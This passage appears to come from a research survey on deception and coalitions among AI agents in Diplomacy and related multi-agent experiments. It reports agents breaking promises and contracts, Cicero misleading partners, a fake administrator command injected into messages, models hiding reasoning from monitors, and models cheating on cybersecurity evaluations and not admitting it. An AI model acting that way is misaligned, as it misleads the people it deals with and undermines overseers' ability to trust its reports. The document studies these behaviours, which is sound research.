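- *Edge* is how much a proposer who breaks the promise gains from the recipient's acceptance.

Suppose England could send its North Sea fleet to Holland, as France suggests, or use it to protect London. France has a fleet in the English Channel and could attack London instead of keeping its promise. The prospects in this table are invented for illustration.

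| English choice | French choice | England's prospects | France's prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Holland | Keep the promise | 0.20 | Not needed |
| Protect London | Keep the promise | 0.17 | Not needed |
| Attack Holland | Attack London | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Protect London | Attack London | Not needed | 0.16 |

The bait is 0.20 − 0.17 = 0.03, so the offer is attractive to England. The switch is 0.20 − 0.11 = 0.09, so the offer is dangerous to believe. The edge is 0.22 − 0.16 = 0.06, so France would gain by breaking it. A neural network combines these three numbers with a representation of the message's wording and estimates whether the message is a lie.

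Wongkamjan and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 messages from the games that Peskov and colleagues had collected, of which 80 were lies.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| The model from Peskov and colleagues | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked directly | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, comparing promises with the orders Cicero predicts | 0.15 | 0.07 |

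CTRL-D flagged 20 messages as lies and was right about 19. Its precision could be lower with new players, because 20 messages is a small sample and the training messages came from the same set of games. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model and a weak baseline. Of the 61 lies that CTRL-D missed, 41 contained no proposal to extract. Correcting the extracted proposals by hand raised recall only to 0.30.

In the one false alarm, Germany recommended a move to Russia and promised not to interfere. Germany could have gained in the short term by breaking the promise, but kept it. The case shows a limit of the method, because bait, switch and edge measure the temptation to betray, and an honest player can face the same temptation as a liar.

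CTRL-D had a precision of 0.73 on a much larger, unlabeled archive of games. Reviewers judged whether a flagged message was deceptive by comparing the sender's promise with the final orders, so this test measured how well the method predicts broken agreements, including promises that were honest when made.

### Agents that break their contracts

Formal contracts remove any doubt about what the players agreed. Kramár and colleagues took agents trained for no-press Diplomacy and gave them two ways to make contracts about the coming turn. In one, two agents can sign a peace contract, which forbids each to attack the other's units, enter or hold the other's supply centres, or help anyone else do so. In the other, agents propose complete sets of orders for both sides, and a contract takes effect only if both choose the same proposal.

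The agents simulate the next turn under each possible contract and look for one that benefits both sides. They use the *Nash bargaining solution*, which selects the deal with the highest value of

(*uᵢ* − *dᵢ*) × (*uⱼ* − *dⱼ*)

where *u* is an agent's expected utility under the deal and *d* is its expected utility without one. Suppose England and France would each have prospects of 0.14 without a deal. A deal that gives England 0.22 and France 0.15 scores 0.08 × 0.01 = 0.0008. A deal that gives each of them 0.18 scores 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016, so the agents would prefer it, although the combined prospects are slightly lower.

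When contracts were binding, agents that negotiated complete sets of orders won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not communicate. With peace contracts, the advantage was at most 56%.

Kramár and colleagues then allowed agents to break their contracts. Even simple *deviators*, which sign contracts and may then violate them, won almost three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts. The researchers responded by making the other agents retaliate against any agent that broke a contract. When most agents did this, simple deviators won less often than agents that kept their contracts.

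Retaliation did not completely remove the incentive to cheat. A deviator that optimised its behaviour against retaliating agents learned to break contracts very rarely, but still gained a slight advantage. Its record would look almost the same as a loyal agent's, like that of a false ally who supports a partner until the final attack. Retaliation also harms the agents that carry it out, and Kramár and colleagues found that a population of retaliating agents was not completely stable if its members could keep learning.

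These experiments also show why an agent that breaks a contract, even an explicit one, did not necessarily lie when it signed. An agent lies if it signs while already planning to do something else. But a programmer could also write an agent that has no plan when it signs and later chooses its orders without looking at the contract.

### Cicero's record

Cicero's designers tried to make its promises match its plans by having it choose moves before writing messages. A planning module passes the dialogue model the orders Cicero intends to give that turn and the orders it seeks from the recipient. Brown and colleagues say that using Cicero's real plan maximises its honesty but risks revealing an attack to the victim.

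Cicero recalculates its plan every time it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays the latest version. When choosing its own orders, it gives a little weight to consistency with what it has said, but it can give different orders if they are valuable enough.

Filters check each message before Cicero sends it. One rejects messages that make the planned orders seem less likely. In a test on 1,013 messages, it caught 65% of those that did not match the plan. Another filter estimates how the other players will react and blocks messages that would reduce the value of Cicero's planned orders, so it can stop Cicero from warning a player about an attack.

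Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 anonymous games in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. It sent 5,277 messages and averaged a score of 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Brown and colleagues describe its dialogue as "largely honest and helpful", but acknowledge that some messages contradicted its plans.

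Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) examined Cicero's communication more closely in 24 games with 69 human participants, who knew they were playing against an AI. Cicero controlled the remaining 99 powers and won 20 games. Before each negotiation, the human players recorded their planned orders. The researchers also logged Cicero's planned orders and used software to extract promises and suggestions from the messages.

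They counted a *broken commitment* when a player agreed to an order and then did not give it, and successful *persuasion* when a player gave an order that someone else had suggested and the player had not originally planned.

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a detected broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
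| Cicero to human | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6% | 7.0% |

Humans persuaded other humans about twice as often as Cicero did. Cicero's strength seems to come mainly from its tactics. In 180 further games between copies of Cicero, communicating about moves gained only about 0.2 more supply centres than sending random messages, a difference that was not statistically significant. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 more centres.

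The software detected fewer broken commitments per message for Cicero than for humans, largely because Cicero sent more messages. Cicero sent about 205 messages per power per game and humans about 107, while the software detected 1.3 broken commitments per power per game for Cicero and 1.4 for humans. In a check by experts, only about half of the broken commitments the software detected were real, and it missed more than a quarter of the real ones.

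Human players thought that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other humans. They admitted to lying in about 5% of their messages to Cicero and about 2% of their messages to one another. Their suspicions were rarely accurate. Of 162 messages from other humans that they thought were lies, the senders had marked only five as lies.

### Did Cicero deceive its partners?

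Cicero's developers argue that it is honest because each message is linked to its current plan. Cicero could promise to support England, then change its plan after hearing from Germany and attack England, which would break the agreement without making the original promise a lie.

Critics point to games that this explanation doesn't seem to fit. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *AI Deception*, describe one in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. Cicero then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and afterwards told Germany that it was ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero could not merely have changed its mind, because it made its promise to England after plotting with Germany.

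The disagreement is partly about where in the system to look for an intention.

On the narrowest view, a message is honest if it matches the orders given to the dialogue model. Experts judged Cicero's unfiltered messages consistent with its plan in 117 of 126 situations. On this view, a message that does not match is a mistake by the dialogue model, since the model is not designed to produce false statements. But a list of orders cannot express every kind of promise. For example, it cannot include the condition in an offer to defend England if someone else attacks.

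An observer can instead ask whether Cicero's planning module had already chosen to betray England when Cicero made the promise. For the North Sea example, a log of the plan at that moment would be better evidence than the conversation alone. If the plan included an attack on the North Sea, the message contradicted it, even if the contradiction began as an error in the dialogue model. If the attack was added later, the plan changed after the promise. Promises about future turns are harder to classify. Cicero's planner chooses orders only for the current turn, and a separate model that imitates humans supplies the future orders used in its messages, so a promise about next year may not correspond to any plan of Cicero's.

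A third view judges Cicero by what its parts do together. Cicero offers cooperation, blocks messages that would reveal enough about its plans to hurt it, and can attack when its calculations change. Its partners may form false beliefs that benefit it, although no single part of the program has the goal of creating them. The actor-critic system described by Jørgensen and colleagues likewise pursued a goal that neither of its parts had.

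Still, a few broken promises are not enough to support the whole-system view, because even a system that replans at random will sometimes mislead people to its own advantage. A stronger test would run Cicero on copies of the same position and vary how much it could gain from a partner's trust. If Cicero gave more reassurance when it had more to gain from a later attack, that would be evidence that the system as a whole uses false assurances strategically. If its messages stayed the same and only its attacks increased, it would look more like an agent that makes sincere short-term promises and abandons them when a better move appears.

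A player deciding whether to leave London undefended needs to know how often Cicero's assurances hold, regardless of which component is responsible when they fail. Someone trying to repair Cicero needs to know which component is responsible, because a better dialogue model would reduce accidental contradictions but would not stop the planner from changing its plan.

### When an alliance never had a shared plan

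If France attacks England after a long alliance, the attack does not show when the alliance stopped being genuine. On Bratman's account of shared intention, France and England never shared a plan if France was pretending from the start. If France was sincere at first, they shared a plan until France changed its mind, which may have been several turns before the attack.

Evidence from before the promise best distinguishes these cases. If France had already agreed with Germany to attack England, or had recorded an attack in its private plan, its promise to England was probably false from the start. The alliance was probably real at first if France's plan matched the promise and changed only after England left London undefended.

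A change of mind can also lead to a lie. Suppose France honestly promises England support, decides an hour later to attack, and then tells England that nothing has changed. A single label for the whole alliance would not show that the promise was sincere and the later reassurance was a lie, so researchers need to record plans throughout the negotiation.

The length of an alliance is weaker evidence of whether it will last. Niculae and colleagues found that a friendship two seasons old had a 35% probability of ending, compared with 23% for one in which the players had helped each other for ten seasons or more. This decline may occur because helping each other makes players more loyal, or because players who never meant to stay loyal leave early, so that the surviving friendships contain a higher proportion of faithful allies.

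Some attacks on former allies are not betrayals. If England and France agreed only to defeat Germany together, their shared plan is complete when Germany falls. A French attack on England the next year breaks no agreement, although it would count as a betrayal under a definition based only on a change from support to hostility.

Cicero is a difficult case because its planner looks for the best orders one turn at a time. It can discuss a long campaign with a human partner, and the two can support each other for years, but Cicero stores no commitment to the campaign that it would later have to reverse. They may share a plan for each turn but never one for the whole war. When Cicero attacks, the human loses a long-term ally, even though Cicero chose the attack through the same one-turn planning that produced its earlier support.

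## Language models as Diplomacy players

Cicero's plan at any moment was a list of orders. A general-purpose language model can also write notes in ordinary language about its promises, its plans and which players to trust. When language models play all seven powers, a researcher can save all their notes, messages and orders.

Replaying a turn can also show how much a single message affected a player's move. Suppose England asks France to support its fleet into Holland, and France does. A researcher can replay the turn 100 times with the message and 100 times without. If France gives the support 60 times in the first set and 15 times in the second, the message raised the probability by about 45 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12. Parallel interests alone could explain the 15 times France gave support without the message. They could also explain part of the increase, because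 the message told France where the fleet was going. Replacing the request with a plain announcement of the English move would help separate the effect of asking from the effect of sharing that information.

Researchers can also test why powers coordinate by replacing the model that plays one of them. If a different model takes over France in the same position and the support order disappears, the position alone doesn't explain that order. If copies of one model play England and France, replacing one copy can show whether their orders matched only because the copies reason alike.

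### A harness for ordinary language models

*Democratizing Diplomacy* presents a *harness*, software that lets any language model play full-press games without special training. It turns the map into text and lists each unit's neighbouring provinces, nearest foreign units and nearest supply centres. The models first exchange messages. Each then summarises the talks, states its plan for the turn and rates every other power on a five-point scale from enemy to ally. Finally, it writes its orders. If a model repeatedly fails to give a usable answer, its units hold.

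In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. Games ended by the in-game year 1925, and models scored points for survival, supply centres and early wins. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2, just ahead of Moonshot's Kimi-K2 with 40.6. Gemma 3 12B came last with 29.4. These models are well behind current ones, so their scores and habits are mainly of historical interest.

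The ratings show each player's view of its alliances, which its partner may not share. Kimi-K2, Grok 4 and DeepSeek gave the same rating as the other player in 60–70% of their relationships, while GPT-4o gave a lower one in over 40%. As models gained centres, they increasingly rated all the other players as enemies, although those players' ratings of them stayed closer to neutral. The study does not report whether two players who call each other allies also support each other's units, so the ratings show what models write about their relationships but are not evidence of coalitions.

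The researchers suspected that o3's good relations made it reluctant to take territory from its friends. In no-press games, where it had no negotiated obligations, o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points (p = 0.021), compared with 0.65 points in full-press games (p = 0.79). This fits their suspicion, but finding a significant gap in only one format does not establish that the two gaps differ.

The harness can also replay a single turn 30 to 120 times, which takes about an eightieth of the computation needed for the same number of full games. In one experiment, all the other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy, and the researchers told the model playing Turkey to win them over by a particular method. Mistral-Small, which played the other six powers, responded better to lies and apologies than to appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. A fake administrator command hidden in a message shifted its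 ratings of Turkey more than twice as far as the best ordinary method. The experiment measured ratings, not orders, so it doesn't show whether Turkey gained allies who would act for it.

### Promises that models broke

To study reliability, *Democratizing Diplomacy* used GPT-4o to find the promises France made and judge whether France kept them in its next orders. The table gives the percentage of promises that each of four models broke in its eight games.

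| Promise | Qwen3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi-K2 | Mistral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out of a conflict | 25.3% | 10.4% | 29.9% | 23.2% |
| Refrain from attacking, or protect | 34.1% | 18.9% | 49.3% | 28.7% |
| Attack together | 62.3% | 59.8% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
| Support a unit or position | 74.4% | 65.8% | 71.8% | 76.0% |

On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%. Kimi-K2 promised joint attacks about twice as often as Gemini did, but this explains little of the gap. With Gemini's mix of promises, Kimi-K2 would still have broken about 48%.

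The paper suggests that models break the promises that would most limit their freedom, but lack of skill could produce the same pattern. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by ordering its units to hold, and many of the smaller models ordered holds more than half the time. Keeping a promise of support requires a correctly written order that matches the other player's move. The harness made this harder because its list of possible orders left out supports for other powers' units, so the models had to work those out themselves. GPT-4o counted a missing support as a broken promise, so if France sincerely promised to support England but wrote the order incorrectly, the table would show a betrayal.

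The labels are uncertain too. The researchers checked GPT-4o's labels on 50 messages by running it at different levels of randomness. The labels agreed 84% of the time, which shows that GPT-4o was fairly consistent but not that it was right.

The notes can provide evidence of intent. In one game, Kimi-K2, playing France, told Italy in the fall of 1906 to pull back two armies and offered to discuss a demilitarised zone in the Alps if it did. Italy complied. In the spring of 1908, France invaded, explaining in its diary that the army in Tuscany could threaten Italy and disrupt its southern holdings by moving to Rome. That entry shows that the attack was deliberate, but to show that the offer was a lie, a researcher would need an entry from 1906 in which France already planned to ignore it.

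In another game, Kimi-K2 played Turkey against o3's Russia, gave up Constantinople for a ceasefire, and kept seeking cooperation while Russia eliminated it. The paper infers that Kimi-K2 adapts to the strength of its opponent. The two games also differed in country and position, so replaying each position with the opponents swapped would test this better.

### How models and people negotiate

Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, compared the style of models' messages with that of human players. They looked for eight tactics, several of which can occur in one message:

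- discussing the sender's or recipient's moves
- sharing information about other players
- giving reasons
- building rapport
- apologising
- expressing personal thoughts
- paying compliments
- offering reassurance

Three of the researchers labelled 128 messages by hand. Their agreement was 0.678, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then tested several small language models against these labels. Qwen3-8B did best when it received both instructions and examples, and the models were more reliable than paid crowd workers. Personal thoughts were among the hardest to identify.

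Li and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to label messages from 4,000 human games for eight tactics. Players who used any of the tactics more tended to gain more centres that year, but the correlations were modest, and the highest was 0.24, for discussing moves. Players who write more also use every tactic more. After adjusting for message length, discussing moves and building rapport were still associated with larger gains, while giving reasons, reassurance and information about others were associated with smaller ones. Talk may not have caused the gains, since a player with a good attack available has more to discuss.

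Li and colleagues compared models with people by having three models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, write a player's next reply in 1,000 conversations from human games. Magistral, the largest, came closest to the human mix of tactics. A Llama model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 differed most, mainly in how it discussed moves and shared information. None of the three matched people well on personal thoughts or reassurance. The human players also hedged, teased one another and returned to old agreements, whereas the models tended to be assertive and formulaic. Further training on 18,420 human messages reduced the differences but did not remove them.

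Because the models wrote single replies, the study could not observe whether they formed alliances or kept promises. It suggests that warning signs in human messages, such as changes in politeness before a betrayal, may not apply to language models. Li and colleagues traced persuasion to the orders players gave in only two examples, both involving humans. In one, Turkey apologised to Russia for an earlier betrayal and proposed a set of attacks. On the next turn Russia made them, and a Turkish army supported the move to Moscow.

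### What changed over 6,400 training games

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* examines how a model's play changes as it learns. The researchers trained Qwen3-235B on full-press Diplomacy, mainly rewarding it for gaining centres. They collected 6,400 games from two training runs, only one of which improved the model's play, and used 900 games from that run for most of the analysis.

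Their main tool was a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to something recognisable, such as royal titles. The features came from a separate model, Gemma 3 27B, as it read the game transcripts. They therefore describe the text the player produced, not the player's own internal plans. The method has four steps:

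1. Record which of about 262,000 features respond to the trained player's messages, reasoning and diary.
2. Calculate whether each feature becomes stronger or weaker over the course of training.
3. Have a language model describe the features that change most and discard the uninteresting ones.
4. Have it group similar features into a *Meta-Feature*, which becomes a hypothesis. Features for Napoleon, empire and royal titles, for example, became the hypothesis that the player increasingly adopts an imperial persona.

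A second method used only summaries. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised each game and then each batch of games, and Claude Opus 4.5 proposed hypotheses from these summaries.

Three developers of the training environment rated 90% of the summary-based hypotheses as helpful, compared with 85% of the Meta-Features and 63% of the single features. But the summary-based hypotheses did worst in a test of usefulness, in which three language models judged which of two short extracts came from later in training, with and without a hypothesis to guide them. The hypothesis significantly improved their answers for 90% of Meta-Features, 45% of single features and 21% of summary-based hypotheses. The test may have put the summary-based hypotheses at a disadvantage, because a 250-token extract can show a royal title but rarely a strategy that lasts several years.

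The researchers then gave the same task to 32 people, who were right 48% of the time without help. The table shows some of the 18 hypotheses they tested.

| Hypothesis about later training | Source | Accuracy with the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Divides the map into "my" and "your" territory more | Features | 100% |
| Focuses more on attacking Germany | Summaries | 89% |
| Builds coalitions around shared enemies more | Features | 75% |
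| Proposes more formal non-aggression pacts | Features | 33% |
| Uses diplomacy more to hide coming attacks | Summaries | 25% |
| Writes in foreign languages more | Features | 20% |
| Struggles less with submitting orders | Summaries | 0% |

Eight of the 18 hypotheses helped, and ten made people less accurate. The figures for individual hypotheses are imprecise because the study collected only 277 responses, an average of at most about 15 per hypothesis. The hypothesis about hidden attacks, the closest to betrayal, was one of the ten that made people less accurate. Some of the extracts for the foreign-language hypothesis did not contain the behaviour.

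None of the findings shows that a coalition existed. The hypothesis about shared enemies concerns one player's rhetoric. The summaries come closer because they mention coordinated alliances against Germany, but the hypothesis people tested was about one player attacking Germany and refusing its offers. To show that there was a coalition, the researchers would have had to check whether other powers agreed to those attacks and gave matching orders.

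They tested whether the learned behaviours help a player win. An untrained Qwen3 model playing France averaged 43.65 points with instructions drawn from ten hypotheses and 38.20 without them. The paper describes ten games in each condition and reports p = 0.006, but that value is consistent with 20 games per condition. With ten, the same averages and spreads give a p-value between 0.05 and 0.07. The instructions combined coalition-building with ultimatums and risk-taking, so the result cannot show whether coalition-building helped.

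### Cooperation under a different scoring rule

In standard Diplomacy, a coalition can gain only at someone else's expense. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changed the scoring so that all seven players could benefit together. Each winter, a player earns one point for every supply center it controls beyond its number of units. If England controls six centers, it earns nothing with six units and four points with two. The game lasts a fixed number of years and has no single winner.

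Welfare Diplomacy changes what an observer should count as cooperation. French support for an English attack on Holland helps an ally in the standard game, but here it may ruin a peace that would have benefited everyone. The clearest sign of cooperation is players disbanding their units, which a count of supports between powers would miss.

Disarming also leaves a player open to attack. Mukobi and colleagues proved that, on a simplified map, players can all disband early without anyone having a reason to cheat, provided the others would rebuild and punish a cheater together. Players who disarm earlier score more but depend more on this threat. Mutual disarmament alone is therefore weak evidence of a shared plan, since each player may just want the points. A joint response to a cheater would be stronger evidence.

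Language models from 2023 could cooperate, but a single *exploiter* could take advantage of them. Players based on GPT-4 disarmed and scored well together, and models captured far fewer centres from one another than in standard games. The exploiter played like the others until they had ten or fewer units between them, or until three years had passed, and then switched to a conquest program. The other players often kept attributing peaceful motives to it long after it began attacking.

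### Does logged reasoning show what a player intends?

Language models' notes seem to supply the record of plans that human archives lack. Researchers could also use these notes to check programs' guesses about players' intentions. One research question in *Richelieu* (2024), which presents an earlier language-model agent for Diplomacy, is whether the agent can infer other players' true intentions.

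A note is better evidence of whether a promise was sincere if the model wrote it before making the promise. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, the models state their plans after negotiating, so a note may record a later change of mind. In Welfare Diplomacy, the models write their private reasoning and intended orders before their messages. To identify a coalition, a researcher needs notes from both sides. If England and France each record the same pair of orders and each expects the other to carry out its part, an agreement is a much better explanation than parallel interests.

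A diary entry may still have little effect on the orders the model chooses. The harness gives the model its recent entries when it writes orders, so a researcher could test this by editing an entry. Suppose France's entry promises support for England, and the researcher replaces that promise with a plan to attack London. If the orders in repeated replays follow the edited entry, such entries can guide the model's play. If the orders stay the same, the model is choosing them on some other basis.

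A note that guides the orders may still leave something out. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

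A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), states that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked without writing out any steps and solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, and that the limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. Noticing that London is undefended is probably easier than solving such a problem, so a current model might plan a betrayal without writing anything about it.

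Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. In an earlier OpenAI study, covered in Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, 13 models controlled their reasoning as instructed between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. The newer models in AISI's tests still had trouble doing this over tens of thousands of words, but a Diplomacy note is only a few sentences long. AISI's finding comes from tests with explicit instructions, and its report gives no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use. According to a later OpenAI study, summarised by the Russian business outlet Инк, the ability to control reasoning does not prove an intention to deceive.

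Models can also omit information without being told to. *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that all five models AISI tested on cybersecurity cheated, and that they often did not mention it in their reasoning. When asked afterwards, they identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

An explicit plan to attack is therefore much stronger evidence than a note without one. Suppose, as in the earlier example of two French supports, that France is three times as likely to be a faithful ally as a false one. Suppose also that a faithful ally mentions an attack on England in 1% of its notes, perhaps as an option it then rejects.

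| How often a false ally writes down its plan | Odds if the note mentions an attack | Odds if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 to 1 that France is false | 7.4 to 1 that France is faithful |
| 10% | 3.3 to 1 that France is false | 3.3 to 1 that France is faithful |

A note that mentions no plan to betray is reassuring if false allies usually write such plans down, but if they rarely do, it barely changes the original odds of three to one.

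Training can also change a player's diary for reasons unrelated to its plans. The Qwen3 model in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* received a small reward for each message and learned to send duplicates. It also began to write duplicate diary entries, although it received no reward for them.

Researchers who need a player with a known intention can program one, as Mukobi and colleagues did with their exploiter. Its programmers knew from the start when it would turn on the others, so its games could test whether an observer or another model can detect a false ally before the attack. But a betrayal programmed in advance may look different from one that a model arrives at during play.

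Researchers can detect some deception from the state of the game, without any notes. *Age of LLM* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-5.5, in a two-player war game with hidden information and non-binding messages. Near the end of the game, 28% of losing players' messages contained threats the players had no means of carrying out. Models also announced building a missile silo only 14% of the time, compared with 41% for producing tanks. The paper notes that the models may have been concealing the silo or may have forgotten to mention it.

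## Experiments on groups of AI agents outside Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, every partner is also a rival, so an observer can rarely be sure that a group has a common goal. Researchers can build simpler tasks in which they set the goals and control what each agent sees. They can then test whether a group of language models does anything its members would not do separately, and whether it behaves as a single agent would on the same task.

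### Information that only the group carries

Suppose a German army holds in Holland, and England and France can take the province only if one moves in and the other supports. Each flips a coin to decide whether to move or support.

| English order | French order | Do they take Holland? |
|---|---|---|
| Move | Move | No |
| Move | Support | Yes |
| Support | Move | Yes |
| Support | Support | No |

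An observer who learns only the English order or only the French order still thinks the attack has an even chance, but one who learns both knows the result. *Mutual information*, written I(*X*; *Y*), measures how much learning *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Here each order alone carries 0 bits about the result, and the pair carries 1.

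Information that several sources carry only in combination is called *synergy*. In this example the result is the *exclusive-or* of two random bits, meaning that it is "yes" when exactly one player moves. A *partial information decomposition* separates synergy from the other ways in which two sources can be informative:

I(*X*₁, *X*₂; *Y*) = unique₁ + unique₂ + redundancy + synergy

The unique parts are the information that only one source provides, and redundancy is the information that either source provides alone. For the attack on Holland, synergy is 1 and the other three terms are 0.

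Synergy doesn't require coordination. England and France flipped separate coins, and the synergy came from the rule for taking a province. Even opponents can produce it. If both players in matching pennies flip their coins, you can't tell from either coin alone whether the two match, so the players generate one bit of synergy.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looked for synergy over time. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not talk or see one another's guesses, and did not know the size of their group. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

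Copies that all make the same guess usually fail. If the target is 137, ten guesses of 13 add up to 130 and ten guesses of 14 add up to 140, so the group swings between too low and too high. It can succeed if seven agents guess 14 and three guess 13, but nobody assigns these roles.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended starting from the midpoint of the remaining range. The second added a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third added a persona and an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

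The first test compares the whole group with its parts:

*S* = I(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σ I(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁)

*V*ₜ is the group's error in round *t*, the total minus the target. *X*ₖ,ₜ is agent *k*'s guess minus an equal share of the target. The score *S* is positive if the group's current error predicts its next error better than the individual guesses do when their separate contributions to the prediction are added up. Riedl sorted each quantity into two bins, high and low, so each could carry at most one bit of information.

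The score falls when agents duplicate one another. If ten agents always make the same guess, alternating between too high and too low, the group's error perfectly predicts its next error, but so does each agent's guess, so the score is 1 − 10 = −9. Ten units that one controller moves in step can therefore produce a strongly negative score, so the formula does not detect common control.

A second test measures the synergy between two agents' guesses in predicting both agents' next guesses. A third test measures how well three agents together predict the group's next error, and how much this improves on the best pair.

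To find out what scores would arise without coordination, Riedl shuffled the records in two ways. One shuffle swapped the guesses among the agents within each round, which kept each round's total but broke any link between an agent and a role. The other rearranged the rounds in short blocks, which broke up the sequence over time. Riedl also subtracted the typical shuffled score from the real one and tested whether the corrected scores tended to be above zero.

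| Result | Plain prompt | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Whole-minus-parts score above zero, corrected | *p* = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | *p* = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | *p* = 0.02 |
| Three agents jointly predict the next error, corrected | *p* = 0.97 | *p* = 0.85 | *p* = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Information added by the third agent | Slightly above zero | About zero | About zero |

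Only the prompt to think about others produced stable joint prediction, and pairs of agents accounted for nearly all of it. Agents given this prompt also differed more consistently from one another, as they would if some had settled into guessing high and others low. But success rates did not differ significantly among the three prompts. The third prompt's indirect effect on success, through increased synergy, fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.053).

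### How strong is the evidence for synergy?

On the whole-minus-parts test, about 21 of the 600 groups (3.5%) had a *p*-value below 0.05, fewer than the roughly 30 expected by chance. The evidence for synergy on this test therefore comes from the corrected scores and from Fisher's method, which combines the *p*-values of many groups into one. The combined *p*-value was below 10⁻¹⁶ for every prompt.

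Both results can be true if many groups had *p*-values that were fairly low but above 0.05. For the combined result to be so strong, the 200 values for each prompt must have had a geometric mean of about 0.18 or lower, compared with 0.37 expected by chance. Either a weak effect in most groups or a small error in the shuffled baseline that recurred in every group would produce this.

The block shuffle is also a fairly easy test. According to the appendix, it moves all ten agents' rounds together, so it preserves what the agents did at the same time. A real score above the shuffled ones shows that the order of the rounds matters, but the order would also matter for ten agents that each followed the feedback and ignored the rest of the group. Riedl dealt with this by removing time trends and comparing the groups with simulated agents that search by halving the range. The whole-minus-parts scores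 stayed above zero, but the simulated agents all guess alike. Independent agents that follow the feedback with some random variation would make a harder comparison.

The test on pairs gives stronger results for individual groups, with about 32% showing a significant result overall, but these results depend on the analysis. The prompt to think about others produced the weakest evidence with two bins, yet it was the only prompt that passed with three bins and the simulated agents as the baseline.

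Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 solved the task about as often as GPT-4.1, and in all three, a third agent did add information to the best pair on the combined test. However, Qwen3 showed no significant joint prediction by three agents. It also tended to keep reconsidering its guess when the feedback seemed contradictory, until Riedl told it to repeat its last guess in such cases.

Even a clear finding of synergy would show only that a group has joint structure, which doesn't establish that it has a goal. The groups with the plain prompt had the strongest whole-minus-parts result but showed no stable joint prediction of the error they were supposed to reduce. A researcher has to give a group a choice between goals to find out what it is aiming at.

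### Teams that choose differently from one agent

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) set two goals that could not both be met. The study gave the same software task either to one agent or to a team of nine copies of the same model. In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not communicate directly with one another.

One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases for an average of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so even a perfect program would have to treat 27 of them, at an average cost of $1,445 per patient across all 100. The second task was to recommend news articles that attracted many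 views but contained little misinformation, although the most popular articles were mostly misinformation.

The table shows how many percentage points lower the teams' safety scores were than those of single agents. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught in the first task and the share of recommended articles without misinformation in the second.

| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
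| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

An observer who applied inverse planning to the Mythos team's program would conclude that the team cared much more about cost than a single Mythos agent does, though its members might not have had that preference. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Coders with narrow assignments were less likely to test the whole program, and if they noticed that it was missing patients, they often treated the problem as someone else's.

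To test this explanation, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, seen it cause harm and tried to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Among runs that matched on these three behaviours, the gap was 4 points, so the behaviours accounted for 84% of it. On the news task they accounted for 16%, which was not significant.

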